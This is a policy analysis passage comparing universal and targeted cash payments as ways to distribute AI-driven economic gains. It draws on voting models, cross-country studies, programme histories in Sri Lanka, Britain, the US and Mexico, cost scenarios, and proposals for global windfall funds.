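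In Gelbach and Pritchett's model, a policymaker first divides the budget between a universal payment and a targeted one, which goes to anyone without taxed earnings. Poor, middle-income and rich voters see that split and then choose the tax rate. The poor pay no tax, so they always want a higher rate, and the rich want a lower rate than the middle group does. The middle group therefore decides the rate. Middle-income voters accept some tax because they might lose their own jobs, and perhaps because they care about the poor.

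Suppose 30 of 100 people are poor and earn nothing, 60 earn $3,000 a month when they have work, and ten earn $6,000. At any time three of the 60 are unemployed. If voters value gains in proportion to their income, the middle group chooses the tax rate that maximizes:

0.05 × log(income without a job) + 0.95 × log(income with a job)

Total earnings are $231,000 a month. With a universal payment and a tax rate of t, everyone receives $2,310t. A middle-income worker pays $3,000t and gets $2,310t back, so raising the payment by a dollar costs her about 30 cents. With a targeted payment, 33 people share the money and each gets $7,000t. The middle-income worker still pays $3,000t but gets nothing back while she is working, so each extra dollar costs her about 43 cents. Because protection against losing her job costs her more under the targeted programme, she votes for less of it.

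| | Universal payment | Targeted, if the budget stayed the same | Targeted, after the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax rate | 21.7% | 21.7% | 5% |
| Monthly budget | $50,217 | $50,217 | $11,550 |
| Payment to each recipient | $502 | $1,522 | $350 |
| Middle-income worker, after tax and payment | $2,850 | $2,348 | $2,850 |
| Rich person, after tax and payment | $5,198 | $4,696 | $5,700 |

Once voters set the budget, the targeted payment to the poor is 30% lower than the universal payment. A policymaker who assumed that the budget was fixed would expect it to be three times as high. Under targeting, middle-income workers take home the same amount but have less to fall back on, and the rich gain $502 a month. Gelbach and Pritchett prove that in their model the poor always do best with no targeting, however risk-averse voters are.

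The model leaves out one large drawback of a universal payment, the effect of higher taxes on work. In the example, the tax rate is more than four times as high under the universal payment as under targeting, yet everyone works and earns as much as before. Gelbach and Pritchett acknowledge that their result is less likely to hold if higher taxes discourage work.

Their targeted payment is also easier to get than many real ones, because every unemployed worker qualifies. A worker who expected to fail a proxy means test after a layoff would have no selfish reason to vote for the programme.

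In other models, too, a programme needs many beneficiaries to survive a vote. *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) describes one in which self-interested voters support a payment only if well over half of them receive it, and another in which support disappears when fewer than two-thirds do. In a third, targeting errors help the programme survive, because middle-income voters may support a narrow payment if they have a good enough chance of getting it by mistake.

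### The paradox of redistribution

The best-known evidence for this argument is Korpi and Palme's *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). They compared 11 rich countries, mostly using household surveys from the mid-1980s, and found that countries that aimed more of their benefits at the poor reduced inequality less, which they called the paradox of redistribution.

They explain this by alliances between classes. When most benefits go to the poor, the middle class gets little and sides with the rich to keep spending down. It joins the working class in supporting a larger budget when it benefits too. Good public pensions also reduce demand for private ones, which tend to be more unequal.

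Testing this requires a measure of redistribution and a measure of targeting. Palme and Korpi measured redistribution as:

R = (G₀ − G₁) / G₀

Here G₀ is the Gini coefficient of income before taxes and benefits, and G₁ is the coefficient afterwards. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. If taxes and benefits reduce it from 0.45 to 0.30, R is 33%.

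The usual measure of targeting is the concentration coefficient, which shows how benefits are spread across households ranked by income. It is zero if all households receive the same amount, negative if poorer households receive more and positive if richer ones do.

Gugushvili and Laenen (2021) review later research in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme’s “paradox of redistribution”* and report that redistribution rose strongly with the size of a country's budget but was less strongly linked to targeting. Korpi and Palme had no suitable data to test whether class alliances form as they described or whether those alliances determine the budget.

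The paradox also counts against basic income, though supporters of basic income sometimes cite it. Palme and Korpi warned that trying to create equality "via equal public transfers to all" also makes success less likely. The systems that did best in their study combined benefits linked to past earnings with generous support for families on low incomes. A middle-class worker with an earnings-linked pension has less need to buy a private one, whereas a small flat payment would replace little of her salary.

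#### Why later studies disagree

The sociologist Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis with later data and found that the link weakened during the 1990s and had vanished by 2005. His analysis covered only ten countries, and two of them accounted for much of the change. Denmark had begun to target more of its benefits, while American benefits had become more universal as the pension system matured.

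Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2016), in *For the Poor, but Not Only the Poor*, extended the comparison to 25 countries. Depending on how they ranked households and counted pensions, more targeting was associated with either slightly more redistribution or no difference. They also looked at individual benefits within each country and found that the countries that redistributed most had some benefits aimed strongly at the poor, usually social assistance, within larger systems that also served the middle class.

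A concentration coefficient can be misleading because it measures who receives the money, not the rules for eligibility. If most children live in poor families, a universal child benefit will look targeted. In 2018 Jacques and Noël tried to avoid this problem by measuring how programmes are designed. Their index combined the share of benefits that are means-tested with the share of all social spending that is private. Across 20 rich countries from 2000 to 2011, they found that the paradox still held, with more universal countries spending more and higher spending reducing poverty. But part of this result is built into the index, since the private share of social spending falls automatically when public spending rises.

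Coady studied 28 high-income countries and found strong support for the paradox of redistribution in social insurance, which consists mainly of pensions, but little in social assistance. Most of the proposed AI payments would not depend on past contributions, so they are more like social assistance.

Comparisons between countries cannot show what would happen if one country changed its rules. A society with strong solidarity might choose universal benefits, large budgets and fairly equal wages without any of them causing the others. García Fuente's *The Paradox of Redistribution in time* followed more than 50 countries over half a century and found that advanced welfare states increased redistribution by becoming bigger and less focused on the poor. This supports the idea that broad programmes grow, although countries also tend to spend more on pensions as they become richer and older.

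Gugushvili and Laenen found that people in countries with more means-testing tend to support redistribution less. But the divisions between classes are about as large in those countries as elsewhere, so the proposed mechanism, alliances between classes, does not seem to explain the pattern. People may simply support programmes that pay them, or that seem fair and hard to abuse.

In 2016 Poland moved from an income-tested child benefit to a nearly universal one that still had an income test for a family's first child. Roost and Gassmann (2024), in *The political economy of targeting*, interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that recipients did not become more supportive of redistribution. Parents excluded by the income test turned against the governing party. The government dropped the test in 2019, so pressure from people just outside the programme may have mattered more than gratitude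 among recipients.

A smaller budget can also achieve a lot if a country targets it well. Gugushvili and Laenen cite research showing that Australia reduced inequality as much as France with about half the spending. They also review a study of 26 European Union countries, which found that countries that targeted child benefits more did not spend a smaller share of national income on them and reduced child poverty more. The countries that reduced child poverty most paid all families something and poor families extra.

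### What happened when programmes narrowed or widened

Programme histories show the order of events, which comparisons between countries often cannot. They also show that a programme can survive while its payments shrink, or pay poor people more while reaching fewer of them. The table lists these outcomes separately.

| Programme and change | Breadth of eligibility | Payment to poor recipients | Survival |
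|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, rice ration replaced by food stamps, 1979 | Narrower | Lost about half its value within three years | Food stamps continued |
| Britain, means test for the winter fuel payment, 2024 | Much narrower, then wider again | Same cash amount | Narrow version lasted one winter |
| United States, Earned Income Tax Credit, 1975 onwards | Wider, but still only for workers | Rose well ahead of prices | More than 50 years |
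| United States, larger child tax credit, 2021 | Wider, then narrower | Rose, then fell | One year |
| Mexico, Prospera replaced by scholarships, 2019 | Wider | Fell sharply | Prospera ended after 22 years |

#### Sri Lanka and Britain

For decades Sri Lanka sold subsidised rice to almost everyone. When the government sharply raised the price in 1953, there was a mass strike and the prime minister resigned. A new government limited the ration to poorer families in 1978 and replaced it with food stamps in 1979. About half the population qualified. The government set the value of the stamps in rupees and did not raise it as prices rose. By 1982 the stamps bought only about half as much food, but there had been no protest on the scale of 1953.

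This is what the argument against targeting predicts. But the same government was opening the economy to markets and wanted to spend less on subsidies anyway. It might have let a universal ration lose value too, as Iran did with its cash payment. The history therefore doesn't show how much of the loss was due to narrower eligibility.

Britain introduced its winter fuel payment in 1997 to help pensioners with heating bills. In July 2024 a new Labour government limited it to those receiving Pension Credit (a benefit for poor pensioners) or certain other means-tested benefits. The number of recipients fell from nearly 11 million to about 1.5 million. Around a third of the pensioners entitled to Pension Credit were not claiming it, which meant that many poor pensioners lost the fuel payment. After heavy losses in local elections, the government restored it in June 2025 to the roughly three-quarters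 of pensioners in England and Wales with incomes of up to £35,000.

The reversal shows how hard it is to take a benefit away from millions of voters. It is weaker evidence that a narrow programme loses its funding, because the means-tested version kept the same payments and ended too soon to show whether they would be cut. Wide eligibility had not protected the payment's real value. The standard amount was still £200, as in 2000, when it bought nearly twice as much.

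#### The American tax credits

In 1991 two American researchers, Theda Skocpol and Robert Greenstein, disagreed about whether programmes for the poor could last. Skocpol pointed to the failure of poorhouses and of pensions for single mothers, and argued for broad programmes that gave extra help to the poor. Greenstein replied that in President Reagan's budget cuts, most targeted programmes had done better than universal ones such as unemployment insurance. He thought a targeted programme could keep its support if it included working families, served people whom voters considered deserving and gave no cash to adults who could work but did not.

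The Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system to people with low or moderate earnings, meets those conditions. Congress created it in 1975 as a temporary measure worth up to $400 a year. Presidents of both parties signed expansions, and by 2025 a family with three children could receive up to $8,046, more than three times the original maximum after adjusting for inflation. The credit excludes people with no earnings, which helps explain its popularity but also means it would not help someone whom AI had left without any work.

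By contrast, Congress approved the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit for only one year and did not extend it. The expansion raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and for the first time gave the full amount to families with little or no income. The families of about 61 million children received monthly payments. Child poverty, by a measure that counts tax credits, fell to 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the expansion lapsed. In an evenly divided Senate, Democrats needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin, a member of their party, who wanted a work requirement and would not support an extension.

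The broad and generous payment did not survive, even though most families with children received it, but the child tax credit itself did. The middle class kept most of its benefit, and in July 2025 Congress raised the credit to $2,200. A married couple can earn $400,000 and still receive the full amount. Many of the poorest families lost the improvement that had mattered most to them and again get only part of the credit or nothing.

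According to City Journal, a conservative magazine, Greenstein has since found that the budgets of some American means-tested programmes, such as Medicaid and food stamps, grew faster than those of Medicare and unemployment insurance. Despite this growth, the 2025 law that raised the child tax credit also extended the work requirement for food stamps and created one for Medicaid in most states.

Studies of cuts in several countries disagree about whether targeted or universal programmes fare better. Gugushvili and Laenen cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's finding that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut means-tested programmes less than universal ones. The universal programmes were larger, so cutting them saved more, and neither leader wanted to appear hostile to the poor. A later study of 18 rich countries from 1990 to 2002 found the opposite on average, but the difference was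 small. In nearly half of those countries, means-tested assistance held its value better than at least one of the main insurance programmes.

#### Mexico

Mexico's Progresa, later renamed Oportunidades and then Prospera, began in 1997, survived two changes of governing party and reached more than 6.5 million households. It used a proxy means test to find poor families and paid them if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. Hanna and Olken suggest that such conditions can make a programme more acceptable to voters, who may want recipients to do something in return.

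President Andrés Manuel López Obrador ended Mexico's Prospera programme in 2019, saying it was corrupt and had failed to reduce poverty. *From Means-Tested to Universal Antipoverty Programs* (Aguilar, González-Téllez and colleagues, 2025) found no published evidence for the corruption claim. Prospera's replacement, the Benito Juárez Scholarships, is open to all families with children at public primary and middle schools in poor areas, while families with children at these schools in other areas still take a proxy means test. Every public high school student is eligible, whatever their family's income.

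By late 2024 the scholarships reached more than ten million households and cost about $3.5 billion a year. Prospera had cost $4.2 billion in 2017, including $1.5 billion for education. The government spent more on education payments than before, but the poorest families received less. Payments to the poorest fifth of households fell by about 20 percentage points as a share of their spending, a cut of more than half. These households had received about six times as much on average as the richest fifth, but now received less than twice as much.

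This contradicts the prediction that a broader programme will attract enough funding to leave the poor better off. However, the comparison covers only the two programmes. The government also expanded a pension for all older people, so some poor households may have gained from that.

Aguilar and colleagues also tested how eligibility rules affected schooling under the new scheme. Dropout from primary schools where every family could claim fell by 0.76 percentage points relative to schools where families had to pass the means test. But they found no clear difference between places just above and just below the poverty threshold that separates the two kinds of school, so the benefit of open eligibility is uncertain. Their results for middle schools are even less reliable.

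Another study, which Aguilar and colleagues cite, estimates the effect of ending Prospera, which neither test measures. It compares municipalities where the programme had covered more or fewer families. It estimates that where coverage had been complete, ending the programme reduced enrolment by 1.3 percentage points in primary school, 3.6 in middle school and 8.9 in high school. High-school enrolment fell most even though every public high-school student could now get a scholarship, possibly because the poorest teenagers lost more than they gained.

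Prospera's end also differs from the decline that Gelbach and Pritchett describe, in which voters gradually reduce a programme's budget. Prospera still had plenty of money when a new president replaced it with a programme of his own. In 2020 Mexico wrote the old-age pension and scholarships for poor students into its constitution, which makes them harder to abolish but does not guarantee that future payments will be generous.

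### Ownership as protection for a payment

All of these programmes began when most adults worked for a living. Some people doubt that any tax-funded payment would be safe if AI made human labour much less valuable. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set out this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially any job.)

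According to one view, the Industrial Revolution gave ordinary people bargaining power. Factories needed literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could organise and strike, so governments and employers had reason to offer them votes and benefits. If machines did all the work, people living on a basic income could not threaten to strike, so they might be unable to defend the payment when the owners of the machines wanted to stop it.

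Trammell and Ho rank the alternatives by how much control they give citizens over capital:

- With a basic income, people can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder, and dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, people own shares themselves, so their dividends do not have to pass through the state.

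In the most extreme version, each citizen could own equipment with a switch that turns it off, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho use this idea to illustrate the principle and warn that it could be very dangerous for essential infrastructure.

They also give the main reply, which is that almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, especially older people. The law, as well as goodwill, keeps the rich paying tax. Someone who cheats faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and they keep paying partly because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but a shock or a new agreement among the rich might end it.

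Pensioners are a favourable case for this reply. They vote in large numbers, many paid contributions while they worked, and most younger voters expect to grow old. Poor disabled people have fewer of these advantages. Supplemental Security Income has lasted since 1974, but its asset limit for a single person has been $2,000 since 1989, although prices have more than doubled. Both groups show that transfers can survive without the recipients' labour, though the transfers differ greatly in how well they protect people.

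If AI took most jobs, people who depended on payments would be a majority, and under simple majority rule they could vote for the payment they wanted. The case for share ownership therefore depends on governments being able to ignore voters once workers can no longer strike. But a government strong enough to ignore most voters could also tax their dividends heavily or take their shares. Ownership would add protection only if courts, companies or foreign governments were willing to defend it.

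Public ownership protects the assets better than the payment, as Alaska's dividend cuts showed. Giving people individual shares avoids an annual vote on how much to pay, but people could sell their shares and be left with nothing unless the law stopped them. Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should not just pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Possible reasons are that many people would save too little, that widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and that a large fund can invest more cheaply.

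Saunders worries in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that AI companies' leaders, who have drafted some of the most prominent proposals for sharing AI wealth, might later withdraw what they give voluntarily. Saunders contrasts these proposals with the New Deal, which American workers won partly through strikes and votes, but acknowledges a strong counterexample in German social insurance. Otto von Bismarck created it in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, and it lasted for more than a century. Saunders argues that durability depends on whether the state can make the people who fund a programme keep paying.

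Even a payment that survives can fall far behind other incomes. If average income grows 3% a year faster than prices, a dividend that starts at 10% of average income and rises only with prices will be worth about 5.5% of it after 20 years, although it will buy as much as before. Dynan and colleagues describe this problem for American pensioners, whose benefits rise only with prices after they retire. But they also note that, outside Social Security and the main health programmes, spending on benefits has had no trend as a share of the American economy for six decades. Legislators have therefore tended to make up for such losses, though not necessarily in every programme.

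### What people say about payments and guaranteed jobs

Saunders writes that people consistently tell pollsters they want to earn a living, not be paid to sit idle. Surveys about automation are less clear. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults to imagine that machines could do many human jobs. In that case, 60% favoured a guaranteed income that would meet everyone's basic needs, and 58% favoured a national service programme that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. The most popular idea, with 85% support, was to limit machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs.

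People could support more than one of these policies, so the figures do not show which they would choose if the country could afford only one. The national service question nearly describes a job guarantee, but it does not say that the work would be useful. Some people might feel differently about being paid to care for a neighbour than about being paid to do by hand what a machine does better.

Support was lower in 2020, when Pew described a specific payment. In that survey, 45% of Americans favoured giving every adult citizen $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked, and 54% opposed it. The 2017 question may have drawn more support because it described an economy in which many people might need the money, the situation in which Gelbach and Pritchett's middle-income voters would be most willing to pay. But the wording of the two questions also differed in other ways.

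In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Fewer than half of those supporters were willing to pay higher taxes themselves to fund it, while about 80% wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay. The survey predates the current generation of AI systems and was taken when mass job losses were a more distant prospect.

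## How the comparison changes with the size and reach of AI gains

Senator Bernie Sanders's office values his proposed fund at $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 to each of 340 million people. In 2020 Pew asked Americans about a much larger payment, $1,000 a month. If the $350 billion went only to the poorest tenth, and officials could find them all, each would get about $10,300 a year.

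### What different payments would cost

An income that people could live on would cost far more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Even $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, put the cost of $12,000 for every adult at about $3 trillion. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) puts the cost of $10,000 per adult at $2.5 trillion.

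| Annual payment | Monthly equivalent | Annual cost | Fund needed to pay it from a 5% dividend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About $1,000 per person | $86 | $350 billion | $7 trillion |
| $10,000 per adult | $833 | $2.5 trillion | $50 trillion |
| $12,000 per adult | $1,000 | $3 trillion | $60 trillion |
| $15,000 per person | $1,250 | More than $5 trillion | More than $100 trillion |

If the $7 trillion fund grew 10% a year after inflation and after paying its dividend, it would take about 28 years to reach $100 trillion in today's money. Shares have grown much more slowly than that over the long run.

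### Four scenarios for the American economy

Dynan and colleagues consider four scenarios for the next 30 years, without estimating how likely each is. In all four, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) grows faster. The table compares each scenario with official forecasts that include only a small effect from AI.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
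|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 points |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | +16% | −49 points |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | +16% | −49 points |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 points |

Without these changes, debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, and it would still rise in every scenario. The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but no greater effect on debt, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of the new capital income. If it collected 25.9%, the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth, debt would be 94 percentage points lower instead of 49.

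Even the fastest growth would take decades to make a basic income affordable. The $15,000 payment would cost about a sixth of the current American economy. Suppose it always cost a sixth of what the economy would have produced without the extra growth, or about 17 units of every 100. In the last scenario, AI adds 9 units to every 100 after ten years, 21 after twenty and 35 after thirty. The entire gain would not cover the payment in year ten, and the government would need about 80% of the gain in year twenty and almost half in year thirty.

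Most people would also still have jobs. A 6% fall in the number of workers is about 10 million people, and paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost around $153 billion, less than half the cost of the Sanders dividend. If job losses are this limited, a targeted payment would cost much less than a universal one, provided officials can identify the people who lost work.

### If the payment replaces existing benefits

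Some supporters of a basic income would pay for it by abolishing other benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein used a 2017 survey to find out who received those benefits. After adjusting for household size, they found that households with an older person received an average of $12,600 per person a year in cash, food benefits and tax credits. Households with a disabled person received $8,000, those with children $2,200 and the rest $500.

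Sharing that money equally would shift much of it to people with higher earnings and away from older and disabled people. The average older person would lose more than a third of their benefits if a basic income also replaced Social Security and public health insurance. If the government kept Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, abolishing the other main programmes would cover only about a fifth of the basic income's $3 trillion cost.

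By contrast, Hoynes and Rothstein expect a basic income on top of existing benefits to shift a great deal of income towards the poor, especially if a progressive tax paid for it. The effect of an AI dividend therefore depends partly on what legislators do with other programmes. For example, someone who gains a $1,000 dividend but loses $2,250 in food benefits is $1,250 worse off.

### When most households need help

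AI could also leave far more people in need than in the scenarios above. In the earlier example of 100 households, 20 were poor, and the test missed 40% of them and passed 10% of the others. Suppose 80 households now need help and the error rates stay the same. The test passes 48 of the 80 and two of the other 20, so a budget of $2,000 a month gives each of these 50 households $40. The 80 households in need receive an average of $24, compared with $20 from an equal payment to everyone, but 32 get nothing.

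| Households in need | Households paid | Payment to each | Average for households in need | In need but unpaid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | $100 | $60 | 8 |
| 40 | 30 | $67 | $40 | 16 |
| 60 | 40 | $50 | $30 | 24 |
| 80 | 50 | $40 | $24 | 32 |

Targeting helps people in need by giving them money that a universal payment would send to everyone else. If 20 of the 100 households are in need, a universal payment sends $1,600 of the $2,000 to the others. If 80 are in need, it sends the others only $400, so even a perfect test could raise the average payment to needy households only from $20 to $25.

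The cost of checking eligibility also matters more when more households are in need. With 20 households in need, checks could use up two-thirds of the budget before targeting lost its advantage in average payments, compared with only a sixth when 80 are in need.

If each needy household has $100 a month, the equal payment now scores slightly higher on Hanna and Olken's welfare function. But assuming constant error rates is probably too pessimistic, because tests usually miss a smaller share of a larger target group. If the test passed 72 of the 80 needy households and eight of the others, each household that passed would get $25, and targeting would again do slightly more good. Needy households would get $22.50 on average, though eight of them would still get nothing.

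### A means test when few people earn wages

Rich countries have good income records mainly because employers report wages, and those records would become less useful if most income came from capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model this possibility, assuming that production requires both machines and the thinking that directs them. In their model, if AI can do all the thinking, machines such as computer chips and robots become the scarce part of production. The owners of these machines receive a share of income that rises towards 100%, while the shares for human work and AI software fall towards zero.

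This is a theoretical limit rather than a forecast, and in the same model workers keep a substantial share of income if even some essential tasks still need a person.

A means test in a fully automated economy would have to measure capital income, wealth and unrealised gains (increases in the value of unsold assets). Suppose two women have no wages. One has $300 in the bank. The other has $4 million of shares in a private AI company that pays no dividends, and she lives on loans secured against them. Both have almost no taxable income, so both pass an income test. A wealth test could exclude the second woman, but administrators would have to value shares that rarely change hands.

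Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also cite an estimate that taxes reach about 60% of the income of the richest 0.1% of Americans when unrealised gains count as income.

Owners can also move capital abroad or understate its value, as Growiec and colleagues point out. This is a bigger problem for collecting tax than for deciding whom to pay. Wrongly giving the shareholder a $1,000 dividend costs the state $1,000, but failing to tax a large gain on her shares could cost hundreds of times as much. A universal payment needs no wealth test, but if a tax on capital funds it, the state still has to measure that capital.

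Very unequal ownership could make some means tests more accurate. If most people own almost nothing, a wealth limit of $1 million would wrongly exclude few of them. A low limit would cause more problems, because someone who had saved $40,000 before losing her job would have to spend nearly all of it to meet a limit like the $2,000 in Supplemental Security Income.

Dynan and colleagues describe an alternative, a consumption tax that exempts moderate spending and so would fall mainly on people with a lot of capital. The shareholder would pay it when she spent the money she borrowed, even if she never sold a share.

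### Paying people in other countries

Most of the poorest people live outside the countries that earn the most from AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that the leading model companies are mostly American or Chinese and that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips. Poor countries may buy AI services without being able to tax much of the resulting profit. They also have little information about their residents' incomes. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, household surveys typically cover between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people in a country.

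A national dividend, however large, pays nothing to people in other countries. The same study estimates that reducing extreme poverty worldwide to 1% would cost $304 billion a year, which is less than the $350 billion Sanders dividend. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that dividend would provide about $43 each a year.

The choice between compensating displaced workers and helping the poor matters even more across borders. In *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, Roy (2026) reports a World Bank finding that jobs in rich countries are over three times as likely as jobs in poorer countries to be exposed to automation by generative AI. A global fund for displaced workers might therefore send much of its money to rich countries, while a fund for the poorest would mostly pay people whose jobs AI had not affected.

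An international fund could not easily pay everyone in a poor country and recover the money from the better-off, because it would have no power to tax them. It could instead choose the poorest areas and pay everyone who lives there. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that choosing recipients by location alone would cost 45% more than choosing them by household traits. However, households would not have to answer questions about their living conditions and possessions, such as their roof or refrigerator.

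Several proposals would fund payments across borders. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant share of any extremely large profits. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a commitment triggered when a single company's profits reach 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion. A related proposal, the Windfall Trust, would hold such money on behalf of all humanity. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, also argues for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*.

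Paying the poorest first would let a small fund do more good, but the trust would need to identify them. A high trigger could delay payments for a long time. *The intelligence dividend*, a forum post, suggests taking a share of profits above 0.25% of world output, or about $275 billion. Even with a second source of revenue, it forecasts raising only a few billion dollars in the first decade.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. Each government would collect the tax on AI that customers use in its country. This would give poor countries some revenue from foreign companies, but not much if they buy little AI. If the 20 million residents of a country spent $50 million a year on taxable AI services, a 10% tax would raise 25 cents per person a year.

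Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI software to become irrelevant as the software's share of income falls. A tax on the full price of tokens might remain relevant for longer, since that price also covers the chips that produce them. Growiec and colleagues also cite a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in a country, which a company could not avoid by moving its headquarters. These contributions would also raise the most money in countries with the highest sales.

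Larger transfers would probably have to come from rich countries or rich individuals. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* puts the cost at 0.3% of world output and suggests that a few very wealthy people could make a material difference. It proposes showing that the approach works before expanding it worldwide.

*The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund about 30 times as large, financed by taxes on the world's rich. It would mainly support climate measures, infrastructure, education and health, so much of the benefit would come as services instead of cash. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* projects that incomes would still rise for 85% to 95% of people in richer countries, but acknowledges that opposition could extend well beyond the ultra-rich.

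### Three ways to spend the same budget

A government can combine universal and targeted payments by paying everyone a small amount, called a floor, and adding a top-up for people in need. Hoynes and Rothstein describe a basic income plan by the political scientist Charles Murray that has this structure. Half of the payment would shrink as a recipient's income rose above $25,000, and everyone would keep the other half.

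The comparison below uses 100 invented households and these assumptions:

- Each design costs $2,000 a month in total, including administration.
- Keeping a list of households and sending the money costs $100. The eligibility test costs another $100.
- The list misses 5% of households, whether or not they are in need, and those households get nothing under any design.
- The test passes 60% of households in need and 10% of the others. These rates include households missing from the list.
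- The poorest households are as likely to pass as others in need.
- The floor is $10 a month, and households that pass the test share the rest equally.
- Nobody pays any of the money back in tax.

| Households in need | Design | Payment if the test passes them | Payment if the test rejects them | In need but paid nothing | Average for households in need |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | Equal payments | $20 (no test) | $20 (no test) | 1 | $19 |
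| 20 | Targeted payments | $90 | $0 | 8 | $54 |
| 20 | Floor and top-up | $52.50 | $10 | 1 | $35 |
| 80 | Equal payments | $20 (no test) | $20 (no test) | 4 | $19 |
| 80 | Targeted payments | $36 | $0 | 32 | $21.60 |
| 80 | Floor and top-up | $27 | $10 | 4 | $19.70 |

The poorest households are as likely to pass as others in need, so the last column also shows what they can expect on average. With 20 households in need, the floor and top-up gives them almost twice as much on average as equal payments and leaves only one with nothing. With 80 in need, it gives them just 70 cents more.

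Under Hanna and Olken's welfare function, the best design depends on how many households are in need and how poor they are. With 20 households in need, each living on $100 a month, targeted payments do the most good. If they live on $40, the floor and top-up does the most good, because even $10 helps the households that the test rejects. With 80 in need, equal payments do the most good at either income, although they barely beat the floor and top-up when households have $100.

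A larger budget can also reverse the result. If it grows to $20,000 a month, while administrative costs stay the same and 20 households live on $100, equal payments provide about $209 to each household on the list. Targeted payments provide $990 to each household that passes, but eight needy households still have $100. Equal payments then score much higher on the welfare function, because recipients gain much less from their last few hundred dollars than the missed households would gain from their first. A government with that much money could reduce the harm by loosening the test, but paying more households would bring the scheme closer to a universal payment.
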